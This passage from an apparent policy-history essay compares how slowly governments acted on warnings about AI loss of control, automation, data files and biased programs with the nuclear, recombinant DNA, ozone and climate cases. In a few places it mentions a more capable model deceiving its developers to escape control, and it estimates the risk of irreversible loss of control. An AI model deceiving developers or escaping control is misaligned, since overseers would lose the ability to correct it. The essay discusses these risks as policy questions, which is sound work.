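Critics have also argued that the warnings serve the companies that issue them. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, argued in 2023 that large companies were encouraging fear of extinction to obtain rules that would burden smaller competitors. In November 2026, a group of critics signed a statement accusing Anthropic of using safety as a brand while lobbying for regulation in its own interest. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long doubted predictions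 of an AI catastrophe, and Nate Soares, who thinks one is likely but still distrusts the company's motives.

Large AI companies have something to gain from strict licensing, which they can afford more easily than new ones can, but their conduct only partly fits Ng's theory. Altman asked for licences in 2023, but his company opposed SB 1047 a year later, although that bill exempted cheaper models and would have mainly affected large developers. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks, and Bengio worked at a university. Companies can also have a commercial interest in reassuring people, as IBM did in 1960.

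## How quickly governments acted on other scientific warnings

The first binding rule on losing control of AI came 63 years after Wiener's article on the subject. The table gives the equivalent interval for four other dangers that scientists described before governments acted on them.

| Subject | First warning | First official step | First binding rule | Years to first step | Years to first rule |
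|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Szilárd's patent application, 1934 | President Roosevelt's uranium committee, October 1939 | US Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 | 5 | 12 |
| Recombinant DNA | Letter in *Science*, July 1974 | US advisory committee, October 1974 | US research guidelines, June 1976 | Under 1 | 2 |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Molina and Rowland's paper, June 1974 | Congressional hearing, December 1974 | US ban on most aerosol uses, March 1978; Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | Under 1 | 4 for the US, 13 for the treaty |
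| Carbon dioxide | Arrhenius's paper, 1896 | Report by US presidential advisers, 1965 | UN climate convention, 1992 | 69 | 96 |

On these figures, the delay in acting on warnings about loss of control looks most like the delay over carbon dioxide. The warning about linked computer files led to a hearing within a year and a law within five, which looks more like the ozone case. But several of the dates are open to dispute, and Arrhenius did not present his work on carbon dioxide as a warning.

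### The atomic bomb

In 1934 the Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd, then a refugee in London, applied for a patent on a nuclear chain reaction, in which particles from one reaction set off the next. Nobody had yet discovered fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium. Szilárd's main example used carbon and beryllium and needed a double neutron that nobody had observed, so it would not have worked.

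The British War Office declined to keep Szilárd's patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to do so in 1936. He had told the Admiralty that the process could contribute to bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs", according to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study by Katja Grace, concludes that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

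It is hard to blame the Admiralty for doing nothing more, since Szilard himself withdrew the patent in a letter dated 21 December 1938, just as chemists in Berlin were discovering fission. According to a note in his *Reminiscences*, he reinstated it by telegram five weeks later.

Once physicists knew about fission, the US government moved faster. Szilárd helped Albert Einstein write to President Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939. An economist who knew the president delivered the letter on 11 October, and eight days later Roosevelt replied that he had set up a committee, according to OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, a US government history. The committee's first funding was $6,000, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

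This letter probably mattered less than its reputation suggests. By early 1941 the committee thought a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely to be ready soon. Wellerstein (2014) argues in *A bomb without Einstein?* that the main push came later that year from Britain, whose scientists had concluded that a bomb would be much easier to build. They convinced Vannevar Bush, who then helped remove the work from the committee's control. Grace also found no sign that the committee caused the work to speed up later.

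Einstein warned Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb and urged him to support research in the United States. The government's response therefore helped create the weapon, and Congress did not pass a law to control it until a year after Hiroshima. Drafting the law took nearly a year, partly because many scientists objected to a bill that gave the army too much power, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Building and using the bomb took up most of the seven years between Einstein's letter and the Act.

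Szilárd had more success with other physicists, many of whom agreed in 1939 and 1940 to withhold sensitive results. The effort needed very few people to agree, but it largely collapsed when Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France insisted on publishing a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. MIRI credits that paper with prompting several powers to start weapons programmes.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA joins genetic material from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working on DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals when a colleague, Robert Pollack, warned that the new molecules might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg put off further experiments because he could not be sure his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities,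 1973-1980*.

By the summer of 1973 researchers had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it worked and replicated. The next July, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would attach DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

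They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee. The NIH did so in October, according to a National Academies chronology. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and recommended resuming most of the work under safety rules. The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976.

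The guidelines required stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. They assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out (P4). They also assigned one of three levels of biological containment. The second level required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

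Every laboratory observed the pause, whereas no leading AI company announced one after the open letter of March 2023. The biologists had several advantages. They named the experiments they wanted to stop, and some of them had invented the methods. They needed only a few months to hold a conference, and the work was not yet earning much money. The NIH paid for most of the research, so after the conference it could enforce its guidelines by refusing grants. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six roughly comparable cases, including this one and the physicists' secrecy. It concluded that researchers or companies are more likely to restrain themselves if the field is small, the risk is obvious and the government looks ready to intervene.

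The guidelines were a condition of funding, not a law, though companies generally followed them too. Congress considered several bills and passed none. Cambridge, Massachusetts, did make binding rules in February 1977, as Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported at the time. If only a law counts, the delay between warning and action was about two and a half years.

The Asilomar response was the quickest of the four, but Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, describes the hazards as "close to non-existent" in retrospect. She adds that the weakened bacteria were hardier than the scientists believed. It is unclear whether the precautions would have worked against something worse. If a dangerous organism would escape about once a month, safety procedures that halve the chance would prevent half the stomach aches it might cause. Grace points out that if the organism could destroy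 civilisation, the same procedures would gain the world about a month.

The organisers also dealt almost entirely with experiments that people could already do. One of them, David Baltimore, recalled that they spent little time on dangers more than five years away. Michie's group at Villa Serbelloni, by contrast, had considered machines that might be fifty years away, and recommended nothing. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can act quickly on an immediate risk in their own laboratories, but weak evidence of how they act when a risk is decades away.

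### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, which made them safe to handle but also let them drift up to the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it on, and can then react with another ozone molecule, so one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of them. Ozone protects people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

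A House subcommittee held a hearing on the paper that December. Oregon passed a law against CFC spray cans in 1975, and federal agencies banned most of them in March 1978. The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, committed its members to halving their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

Comparing the federal and international dates is useful because both actions followed the same warning about the same chemicals. Manufacturers could easily replace the CFCs in spray cans with a pump or another gas, but refrigerators and air conditioners needed new chemicals, which took much longer to develop. A treaty also required many governments to agree, although only a few large companies made most of the world's CFCs.

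Measurement also helped. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen sharply every spring, which anyone could check with instruments. When governments signed the treaty, scientists had not yet proved that CFCs were the cause, but ozone loss was no longer just a prediction.

MIRI's 2013 *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly human abilities) suggests that the treaty on CFCs may be a case of "surprising swiftness". The researcher reached this tentative judgement after summarising the first 100 pages of one book. Thirteen years from warning to agreement was quick for a treaty, but CFCs kept accumulating in the meantime, and they stay in the air for decades.

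### Carbon dioxide

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how much the Earth would warm if the air held more carbon dioxide. He found that each doubling of the gas would raise the temperature by roughly the same amount, a relationship that climate scientists still use. But he expected the warming to benefit people, and he badly underestimated how quickly they would burn fossil fuels. According to MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?*, anyone who had acted on his views might have burned coal faster. His paper reported a discovery but gave no warning, so the 96 years between it and the climate convention do not show that governments ignored a warning for a century.

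In 1965, scientists advising President Johnson warned that carbon dioxide from fuel might noticeably change the climate by 2000. MIRI dates the start of wider concern to the early 1970s, when it was still unclear whether carbon dioxide would warm the Earth more than smog particles cooled it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), an international scientific body, published its first report in 1990, and governments adopted the UN climate convention two years later. The convention is binding but set no numerical limit on any country's emissions. Governments first agreed to such limits in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997.

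Almost every factory and household burned fossil fuels or used electricity generated from them, so many more people had to change their behaviour than with CFCs. Cheap substitutes were also scarce. The damage was harder to measure because it came slowly and on top of natural changes in the weather. MIRI adds that policy-makers had little personal reason to act, since most of the harm would fall on poor people in other countries.

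Only a few companies make the leading AI models, as with CFCs, but a great many users would lose a lot by going without them, as with fossil fuels.

### MIRI's search for lessons

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, asked Jonah Sinick to look into an objection to its work. The objection was that even if dangerous AI might arrive later in the century, nobody could know what to do about it so far ahead. Sinick and MIRI's director listed cases in which people had predicted something at least ten years in advance and acted on it. *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Sinick, 2013) gives the list, which includes Arrhenius, Szilárd, Asilomar and Wiener.

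MIRI published the first findings after only a few investigations. It judged Wiener's fears about automation "naive" and thought he could have made better predictions even at the time with better methods. The depression Wiener forecast did not come. But Sinick had also accused him of hardly changing his mind as evidence came in. When a reader asked what evidence he meant, Sinick could not remember, and said he did not necessarily stand by the remark.

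The original list named Wiener for his 1960 warning about the dangers of AI, but the findings covered only his forecast about jobs. The word "naive" therefore has no bearing on whether he was right that people might lose control of machines. Sinick blamed the failed forecast on Wiener's method and did not think it showed that useful predictions about AI were impossible.

In its companion study of policy-makers, MIRI found the 2008 financial crisis more informative than climate change. The crisis hurt many people in power, so they had good reason to prevent it. The regulator Brooksley Born had warned them about the risks banks were taking, but they failed to act. Sinick called this a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would handle AI well.

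### How AI Impacts scored prescience

*Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examined the narrower question of whether anyone had tried, successfully or not, to deal with a severe, complicated and unfamiliar danger decades ahead, with little support from other scientists and little chance to learn from mistakes. The group collected 20 leads by searching the internet, asking colleagues and offering a reward. One researcher, Rick Korzekwa, spent about 30 minutes on each.

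He rated each case from 0 to 10 on seven criteria and took a weighted average.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| How many years ahead people acted | 20 |
| How little feedback they had while working on a solution | 10 |
| How complicated a prediction they needed | 5 |
| How new the threat was | 3 |
| How severe it was | 2 |
| How little other scientists worried about it | 2 |
| How specific the solution was to this threat | 2 |

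The number of years has a weight of 20 out of 44, so it counts for almost half the score. A formula converted the years into points, giving 2.75 for acting with no notice, 7.1 for acting ten years ahead and 9.6 for twenty. A case with a middling 5 on everything else scores (20 × 2.75 + 24 × 5) ÷ 44, or about 4.0, if people acted with no notice, and about 7.1 if they acted twenty years ahead. The higher score would have tied for first place among the new cases.

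Korzekwa could rate 19 of the 20 cases, and they averaged 5.6. For comparison, he also rated Asilomar, which scored 5.7, and Szilárd, who scored 7.24, higher than any of the 19. AI Impacts found no clear example of what it was looking for, though it thought six cases deserved more study, including preparations for solar storms and work on codes that a quantum computer could not break.

The scores are very uncertain. Korzekwa also estimated a low and a high value for each case, and on average the high value was 80% above the low one. At that average, a case with a low estimate of 4.0 would have a high estimate of 7.2, a range that covers most of the table. AI Impacts called the ratings highly subjective, and nobody else scored the cases independently.

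Alexander Fleming's warning about antibiotic resistance, the case with the highest score, shows how a half-hour assessment can go wrong. Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that careless use could make bacteria resistant. Doctors had already described resistant staphylococci by 1942, but AI Impacts wrote that his warning came more than 20 years before the first documented resistance. If Korzekwa gave the case 9.6 for the supposed 20-year lead, correcting that to 2.75 would cut its total score from 7.11 to about 4.

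Even Szilárd's place at the top is debatable. Two projects with similar aims disagreed about him, their best-known example. In 2013, Sinick dismissed Szilárd's secret patent as an unimpressive prediction, because anything that releases a huge amount of energy can obviously be used as a weapon. AI Impacts gave Szilárd more credit for acting when other physicists were not interested.

The survey is some evidence that the long delay after Wiener's warnings was not unusual. If people rarely prepare decades ahead for an unfamiliar danger, governments are unlikely to do so routinely. But the survey's 20 leads, which came from friends and web searches, are too few to show that such preparation never happens.

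### Forgotten warnings and movable dates

People remember Szilárd because the bomb worked and Arrhenius because the Earth warmed, but hardly anyone studies scientists whose warnings proved wrong. Readers of Sinick's post raised this selection problem at the start of his project, and one thought it made the ratio of successes to failures in his list almost meaningless. Sinick replied that this was too strong, and that he was not just counting successes and failures.

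A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Scientists give a government 100 warnings, of which 10 are correct, and nobody can yet tell which. The government has time to act on 20 and picks them at random, so on average it acts on 2 of the correct ones. Historians later write only about the 10 real dangers and find that officials neglected 8 of them. This record would look like gross negligence, even though the officials could have been sure of catching all 10 only by acting on all 100 warnings, 90 of them false.

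Successful warnings can also be overlooked, because if a government acts in time, the disaster does not happen and the warning may look mistaken afterwards. One reader of MIRI's findings made this point. Another suggested reducing selection bias by choosing a field and studying every long-term prediction in it, for example by taking the first 100 results of a database search. Neither MIRI nor AI Impacts chose its cases that way, and the four cases in this comparison are also famous.

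The choice of starting date distorts the comparison at least as much. In 1914, H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in his novel *The World Set Free*, which AI Impacts considers a moderately good example of early action. Congress appears to have acted far more slowly if the count starts with the novel rather than with the bombing of Hiroshima.

| Rule | Starting point | Years |
|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Wells's novel, 1914 | 32 |
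| | Szilárd's patent application, 1934 | 12 |
| | Einstein's letter, 1939 | 7 |
| | Hiroshima, 1945 | 1 |
| UN climate convention, 1992 | Arrhenius's paper, 1896 | 96 |
| | Warning from Johnson's advisers, 1965 | 27 |
| | First IPCC report, 1990 | 2 |

Wiener's 1960 article is a better starting point than Arrhenius's paper because Wiener, unlike Arrhenius, said the effect would be harmful. But like Szilárd in 1934, he was writing before anyone knew how to build the thing he feared. Szilárd's idea became urgent when chemists discovered fission, and officials responded within a year. Warnings about AI became more urgent in a similar way when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and Biden issued his order eleven months later.

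The comparison can't show how long a government should take to act. Ord (2022), a philosopher who studied the development of the atomic bomb for lessons about other technologies, advises treating its history as another traveller's account of a nearby country rather than as a map. The ozone case is probably the most useful for regulators, because the same warning led to a rule in four years where substitutes were easy to find and in thirteen where they were not.

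## Explanations for the delay and how they fare against the record

Governments took about five years to act on warnings about linked computer files and 63 to act on warnings about loss of control. At least seven explanations could account for delays like these, and several may be true at once.

### Nothing yet to regulate

One explanation for the delay is that a government can hardly regulate machines that nobody has built. The researchers at Villa Serbelloni used a version of this argument in 1972, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes a recent one, that rules aimed at the threat from AI should wait until "regulators would enjoy greater knowledge".

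If this explains the delay, rules should appear soon after the machines spread. That happened with computer files on people. Few organisations had large ones before the 1960s, and Hesse passed its data protection law in 1970. The explanation also fits the warnings about loss of control for most of the period, since a law on learning machines in 1960 would have applied to little besides Samuel's checkers program.

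The delay in regulating biased programs can't be explained by a lack of practical use. When Friedman and Nissenbaum published their paper on such programs in 1996, airlines and hospitals had relied on some of the systems it described for years, and American lenders had been scoring applicants by formula since at least the 1970s. The EU adopted its AI Act 28 years after the paper.

A government can also rule out a use before the machine exists. In 1960, Wiener feared that a computer might decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Any such computer would have belonged to a government, which could have forbidden that use in advance. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) suggests that limits on military AI in nuclear command and control are now gaining support.

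### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that while a technology is new and people could still control it, they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, control has become "costly and slow" because companies and customers depend on the technology. Genus and Stirling quote the central passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

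The AI Act shows how regulation can come too late. Legislators now know what CV-sorting programs can do to job applicants, but they have largely exempted the programs already on sale.

Legislators avoided the trap with the computer files of the 1960s. Paul Baran warned about linking the files while credit bureaus were still moving their records onto computers, and legislators acted before the new systems were established. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, offers a reason. If a new technology does harm in a familiar way, regulators do not have to wait to find out how. The article's examples are mostly pollutants, but the reasoning also applies to files, because a false entry on a paper record could prevent someone from getting a loan long before computers existed.

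A machine that pursues a badly chosen goal too quickly for anyone to stop it was a much less familiar danger. According to the article, a newly discovered way of doing harm should cause more delay than a new technology. This may partly explain why officials understood Baran sooner than Wiener.

Collingridge thought nuclear power was a leading example of his dilemma, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts nuclear power's safety record as a success. About 35 people died soon after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and scientists projected about 4,000 later deaths from cancer. Pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. The article attributes nuclear power's record to the small number of plants, their skilled operators, several layers of protection and wide agreement that strict controls were necessary. Similarly, only a few companies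 build the most capable AI models, but there is no comparable agreement that those models need strict controls.

Collingridge did not consider the dilemma hopeless. He wanted people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. According to Genus and Stirling, he also recommended keeping several options open, avoiding large fixed costs, and looking for errors even after a technology was in use.

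### Cultural lag and the pacing problem

Many people attribute the delay to law changing more slowly than technology. The best-known version of this idea is "cultural lag", which the American sociologist William Ogburn described in 1922. He argued that tools and machines usually change first, while the customs and laws governing their use change later, and that the old laws work badly in the meantime.

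Ogburn tested the idea on industrial accidents in the United States. Under the old law, an injured worker had to sue his employer. He could lose if he had accepted the risk by taking the job, if he had been careless, or if a fellow worker had caused the accident. That law was tolerable while accidents were rare. By about 1915 most industrial states had replaced it with laws under which injured workers received compensation almost automatically.

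To measure the lag, Ogburn also had to decide when the country first needed such laws. He had no accident figures for 1870, but about 3.5 million men then worked in industry, transport and trade. At the 1913 death rate of roughly one in a thousand, about 3,500 of them would have died each year. He concluded that the need arose between 1850 and 1870, so the lag was about half a century.

The weak point is deciding when the laws became necessary. Someone who chose 1890 would get a lag of 25 years from the same evidence. Critics attacked the concept as subjective, according to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, and Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, finds that it assumes progress and relies on selective evidence. Ogburn's own account also shows that machines do not determine the length of the delay, since Germany and Austria passed compensation laws in the 1880s, some thirty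 years before most American states.

Ogburn connected cultural lag with unemployment caused by machines. *'The Machine Takes Our Jobs Away'* (Kim and Solovey, 2022) traces his views partly through his work for a presidential research committee, which reported in 1933. Officials therefore had access to an expert on machines and jobs fifteen years before Wiener published *Cybernetics*. Wiener added the computer and the threat it posed to office work.

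The legal scholar Gary Marchant and his colleagues wrote about the same difficulty in 2011. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines this "pacing problem" as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technology. Legislatures deadlock, agencies take years to write rules, and courts take years to decide cases. The standards for the AI Act, which missed two deadlines, are an example of the pacing problem.

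Slow procedure explains only the delay after somebody proposes a rule. The European Commission proposed the AI Act nearly 25 years after Friedman and Nissenbaum's paper, and the EU then passed it in a little over three. President Kennedy sent Congress his retraining bill more than twelve years after *Cybernetics*, and it became law in about ten months. In both cases, most of the delay came before the legislature had a bill to consider. Governments can also move very fast when they already have the power they need, as the export controls on Anthropic's models showed in June 2026.

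### Problems, proposals and political openings

The American political scientist John Kingdon offered an account in 1984 that makes more sense of the years before a bill. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain that he separated three things that people often imagine happening in order:

- Officials pay attention to a problem, sometimes after a sudden "focusing event" such as a disaster or scandal.
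- Specialists have a workable proposal, which they may have spent years revising to make it affordable and acceptable.
- Politicians have a motive and an opportunity to adopt it, perhaps because an election has changed who holds power.

All three have to come together during a short "window of opportunity", and most windows close before anyone uses them. Attention can fade within weeks, while a good proposal takes years to prepare, so the proposal usually has to exist beforehand.

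The US Privacy Act of 1974 fits Kingdon's account very well, because Willis Ware's committee had its principles ready when Watergate gave Congress a reason to use some of them. The account also explains why Edmund Berkeley's 1949 proposal for a regulator of thinking machines failed. No official was worried about the problem, and no group of specialists spent the following years turning his few sentences into a workable plan.

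Hesse fits Kingdon's theory less well. It legislated after setting up a central computing service, with no event like Watergate to force the issue. Kingdon's supporters can fairly answer that a focusing event helps but is not essential. But this makes the theory harder to test, because they can explain any law that passes by saying the three conditions met, and any that fails by saying one was missing. Cairney and Zahariadis themselves ask whether researchers can turn the metaphor into something they can measure. Researchers have nonetheless used it widely, with 311 substantial applications between 2000 and 2014, in at least 65 countries, by one count.

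DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis say the theory is meant for situations where people can think about the same problem in more than one way. The Senate hearing of May 2023 was a good example, because the discussion moved easily from superhuman machines to jobs.

### Who had a reason to organise

Well before Kingdon, political scientists studied how powerful groups keep disputes off the agenda. Cairney and Zahariadis trace this work back to E. E. Schattschneider's 1960 book. New technology gives such groups an advantage. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out, the benefits usually come quickly and go to identifiable owners and customers, while the harms come later and fall on many people. A company that might lose money from a rule therefore knows whom to lobby before the people who need the rule do.

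On this account, concerns backed by an organised group should reach governments first. Concern about jobs did, with Walter Reuther speaking for the auto workers. Applicants rejected by a biased program are much less able to organise, because they rarely know that the program exists, let alone who else it rejected.

The fight over the National Data Center had the opposite outcome. Social scientists wanted the center and had a detailed plan for it, while the millions of people in the government's files had no union. A few congressmen still raised enough alarm to help stop it, perhaps because nearly every voter had a file and the congressmen didn't need an organisation to tell them the issue would be popular.

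Reuther's success was also limited, since the retraining law did not pass until unemployment was high. An organised group seems to have been better at getting officials to listen than at getting a law passed.

### What researchers chose to do

Powell partly blames the researchers. The group at Villa Serbelloni put off action and sent its conclusion to the foundation that had paid for the meeting, although only a government could have carried out some of its remedies. Michie, whose funding was under threat, wrote that James Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it". Powell also thinks the group's interest in machines with human intelligence distracted it from harms that would come sooner, and she sees the same habit among researchers today.

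Wiener also appealed mostly to unions, managers and scientists, who could not pass laws. Paul Berg's group, by contrast, asked a government agency for a committee on recombinant DNA and got one within months.

But direct appeals to government don't always lead to laws. In 2023 neither the open letter's call for a pause nor Sam Altman's request for a licensing agency produced a law. France had acted in 1978 without any comparable campaign by computer scientists.

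### Vague and mistaken warnings

Officials may also have had good reasons to ignore some warnings. Wiener's forecast of a depression was wrong, and his better-reasoned 1960 article didn't propose any rules.

The term "artificial intelligence" makes this worse. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts AI, cloning and nanotechnology among the technologies whose names cover too many different activities. A rule based on such a name may burden harmless uses and miss dangerous ones, or researchers may get around it by slightly changing their methods, as they did with clumsy attempts to ban cloning. The EU partly avoided this problem by classifying AI systems mainly by use.

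Two cases suggest that vagueness was not the main cause of delay. Friedman and Nissenbaum gave a precise warning, but eighteen years passed before the White House discussed the subject as a general problem. The one-sentence statement on extinction was vague, yet AI companies made their promises to the White House only seven weeks later. Those promises were voluntary, however, so a vague warning may be enough to get attention without being much use to someone who has to write a rule.

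### Did the warnings cause the rules?

A short interval between a warning and a rule does not prove that the warning caused the rule. The spread of computers could have alarmed researchers and legislators independently. Baran and Congressman Gallagher, for example, could both see in 1966 what was happening to files.

If awareness among researchers had been enough, Wiener's 1960 article should have led to some official response long before 2016. The French law shows that a government can act without much help from researchers once its own use of computers frightens people. The spread of the technology therefore probably explains most of the timing, at least for records and automated decisions.

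Loss of control may be different. Anyone refused a loan could see that something had gone wrong, but using ChatGPT in 2023 did not show people that a more capable model might deceive its developers to escape control. Yet President Biden's order mentioned this danger within a year of ChatGPT's release, so the idea almost certainly came from researchers, directly or indirectly, even if ChatGPT made officials willing to listen. Warnings matter most when the public cannot see the harm for itself, as with the ozone layer in 1974.

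Researchers have also supplied concepts and measurements, with mixed results. I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion reappears in California's 2026 recommendations. Mathematicians had proved by 2017 that certain tests of fairness conflict with one another, but the AI Act does not settle that conflict.

Experts' influence is easiest to trace when they draft the rules, because anyone can compare their draft with the law. For example, several of the principles that Ware's committee wrote reappear in the Privacy Act. But a cabinet secretary had invited the committee to do this work after deciding that the subject needed attention. Such drafting can greatly improve a law without being the reason the government passed it.

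### The case for waiting

Waiting is sensible if a government will soon learn whether a danger is real and little harm will happen in the meantime. Suppose a rule costs 10 units, and there is a one-in-five chance that the danger it prevents is real. If the government acts now, it pays 10. If it waits until it knows, it pays only if the danger is real, which averages 2, but it can't prevent any harm that happens before then.

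| | Cost of the rule later | Harm while waiting, if the danger is real | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow harm | 10 | 20 | (10 + 20) ÷ 5 = 6 | Wait |
| Fast harm | 10 | 60 | (10 + 60) ÷ 5 = 14 | Act now |
| Slow harm, but change becomes expensive | 40 | 20 | (40 + 20) ÷ 5 = 12 | Act now |

The last row illustrates Collingridge's dilemma with numbers. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives a climate example with the same pattern. Waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but slow learning and a risk of sudden, irreversible change favour early action.

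Waiting to regulate AI had some merit, because a law written in 1972 would have described programs quite unlike the neural networks of 2026. *Architecture Without an Architect?* argues that AI mostly changes activities that existing law already covers, and that some early attempts to regulate cyberspace went too far.

But the numbers hold only if somebody uses the delay to learn. Between 1960 and 2016 hardly any official was studying loss of control, so governments learned much less in those decades than they could have. Waiting also harms people who have no say in it. Ogburn estimated that 300,000 American men died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910. He thought earlier compensation laws would have prevented many accidents, because employers who have to pay for injuries try harder to prevent them.

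International law offers a partial answer to those who want certainty before governments act. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* points out that, under the Rio Declaration of 1992, states should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against irreversible damage. Governments can still disagree about which measures are cost-effective.

### What earlier rules could have done

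The strongest case for earlier rules concerns automated decisions, because American credit-scoring rules already offered a model in 1977. Those rules required testing the system and explaining refusals, and governments could have applied the same duties to hiring or university admissions without any new discovery.

Such a rule in Britain could have helped at St George's, where the biased program did all the initial selection for about four years before Joe Collier discovered the bias. The program may have unfairly denied interviews to up to 60 applicants a year, or about 240 in total. If the school had had to give honest reasons, a rejected woman would have learned that her sex had counted against her. The rule would also have met Collingridge's test, since a duty to give reasons is easy to impose and to repeal.

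It is much harder to think of an early rule that would have prevented loss of control. Nobody in 1980 could have written a useful safety test for a 2026 model. A small public office that followed the research, much like the body Berkeley wanted in 1949, would have been more practical. Britain did not set up an institute to test advanced models until 2023.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that Collingridge's dilemma results from human decisions and institutions, so governments can overcome it with early rules that they adapt to new evidence. The AI Act partly tests this approach. Legislators amended it within two years, mainly to gain time and only partly because they had learned more about the harms.

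### How much time safety research might need

Economists have begun to study what delaying AI development would achieve. Some of this work, which Gan surveys, looks at how fast people should adopt a technology while still learning about its harms. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) instead asks whether a government could promise both to keep the monthly risk of irreversibly losing control of AI below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival could not catch up.

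Whether it can keep both depends on how much protection a month of safety research buys, which nobody has measured. In Gan's main scenario, the calculation goes like this:

1. Without new safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times.
2. If a company used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take about three months, or roughly 17 months in total.
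3. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so a year's delay allows 30 months.
4. Research could therefore be somewhat less productive than the scenario assumes, but below about 57% of that level (17.2 ÷ 30) no policy could keep both promises.

Gan proposes doing the safety research first and then developing the models on the original timetable. The company's computing power quadruples each year, so if it starts development a year late, it can keep to the timetable with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use others for more safety research. At the lowest productivity for which one version of this plan keeps both promises, that version would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including all of the value from the first two years.

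The scenario takes its main figures, including the 75%, from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. It also assumes that the rival country cannot react to the delay. The percentages are therefore much less certain than the reasoning behind them, which is that a pause protects people only if somebody uses it to make the next models safer. A regulator who didn't know how productive safety research was could not honestly promise that a one-year pause would be enough.

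### The explanations compared

The table gives a judgement of how much of each delay an explanation accounts for. The four delays run from *Cybernetics* to the retraining law, from Baran's warning to Hesse's law, from Friedman and Nissenbaum's paper to the AI Act, and from Wiener's article to Biden's order.

| Explanation | Jobs, 1948–1962 | Computer records, 1965–1970 | Biased programs, 1996–2024 | Loss of control, 1960–2023 |
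|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet to regulate | Some: automation was still spreading | Little: large files were already appearing | Little: such programs were in use | Much, until the 2020s |
| Collingridge's dilemma | Little: the feared harm was easy to describe | Little: the harm was familiar | Some: bias was hard to see and the programs were established | Some: the danger was unfamiliar |
| Slow law | Little: under a year to pass the bill | Some: the whole delay was short | Little: about 3 of 28 years | Little: the order came 7 months after the 2023 letter |
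| No meeting of problem, proposal and politics | Much: high unemployment created the opening | Some: Hesse acted without a major scandal | Much: scandals came late | Much: ChatGPT created the opening |
| No organised group | Little: unions were active early | Little: most voters had files | Some: rejected applicants could not find each other | Some: nobody had yet been harmed |
| Researchers' choices | Little: Reuther took the issue to Congress | Little: Baran testified | Some: the 1996 paper was addressed mainly to engineers | Some: Wiener and the Serbelloni group asked for no law |
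| Vague or mistaken warnings | Some: the predicted depression did not come | Little: the warnings were specific | Little: the 1996 paper was precise | Much, at least before 2014 |
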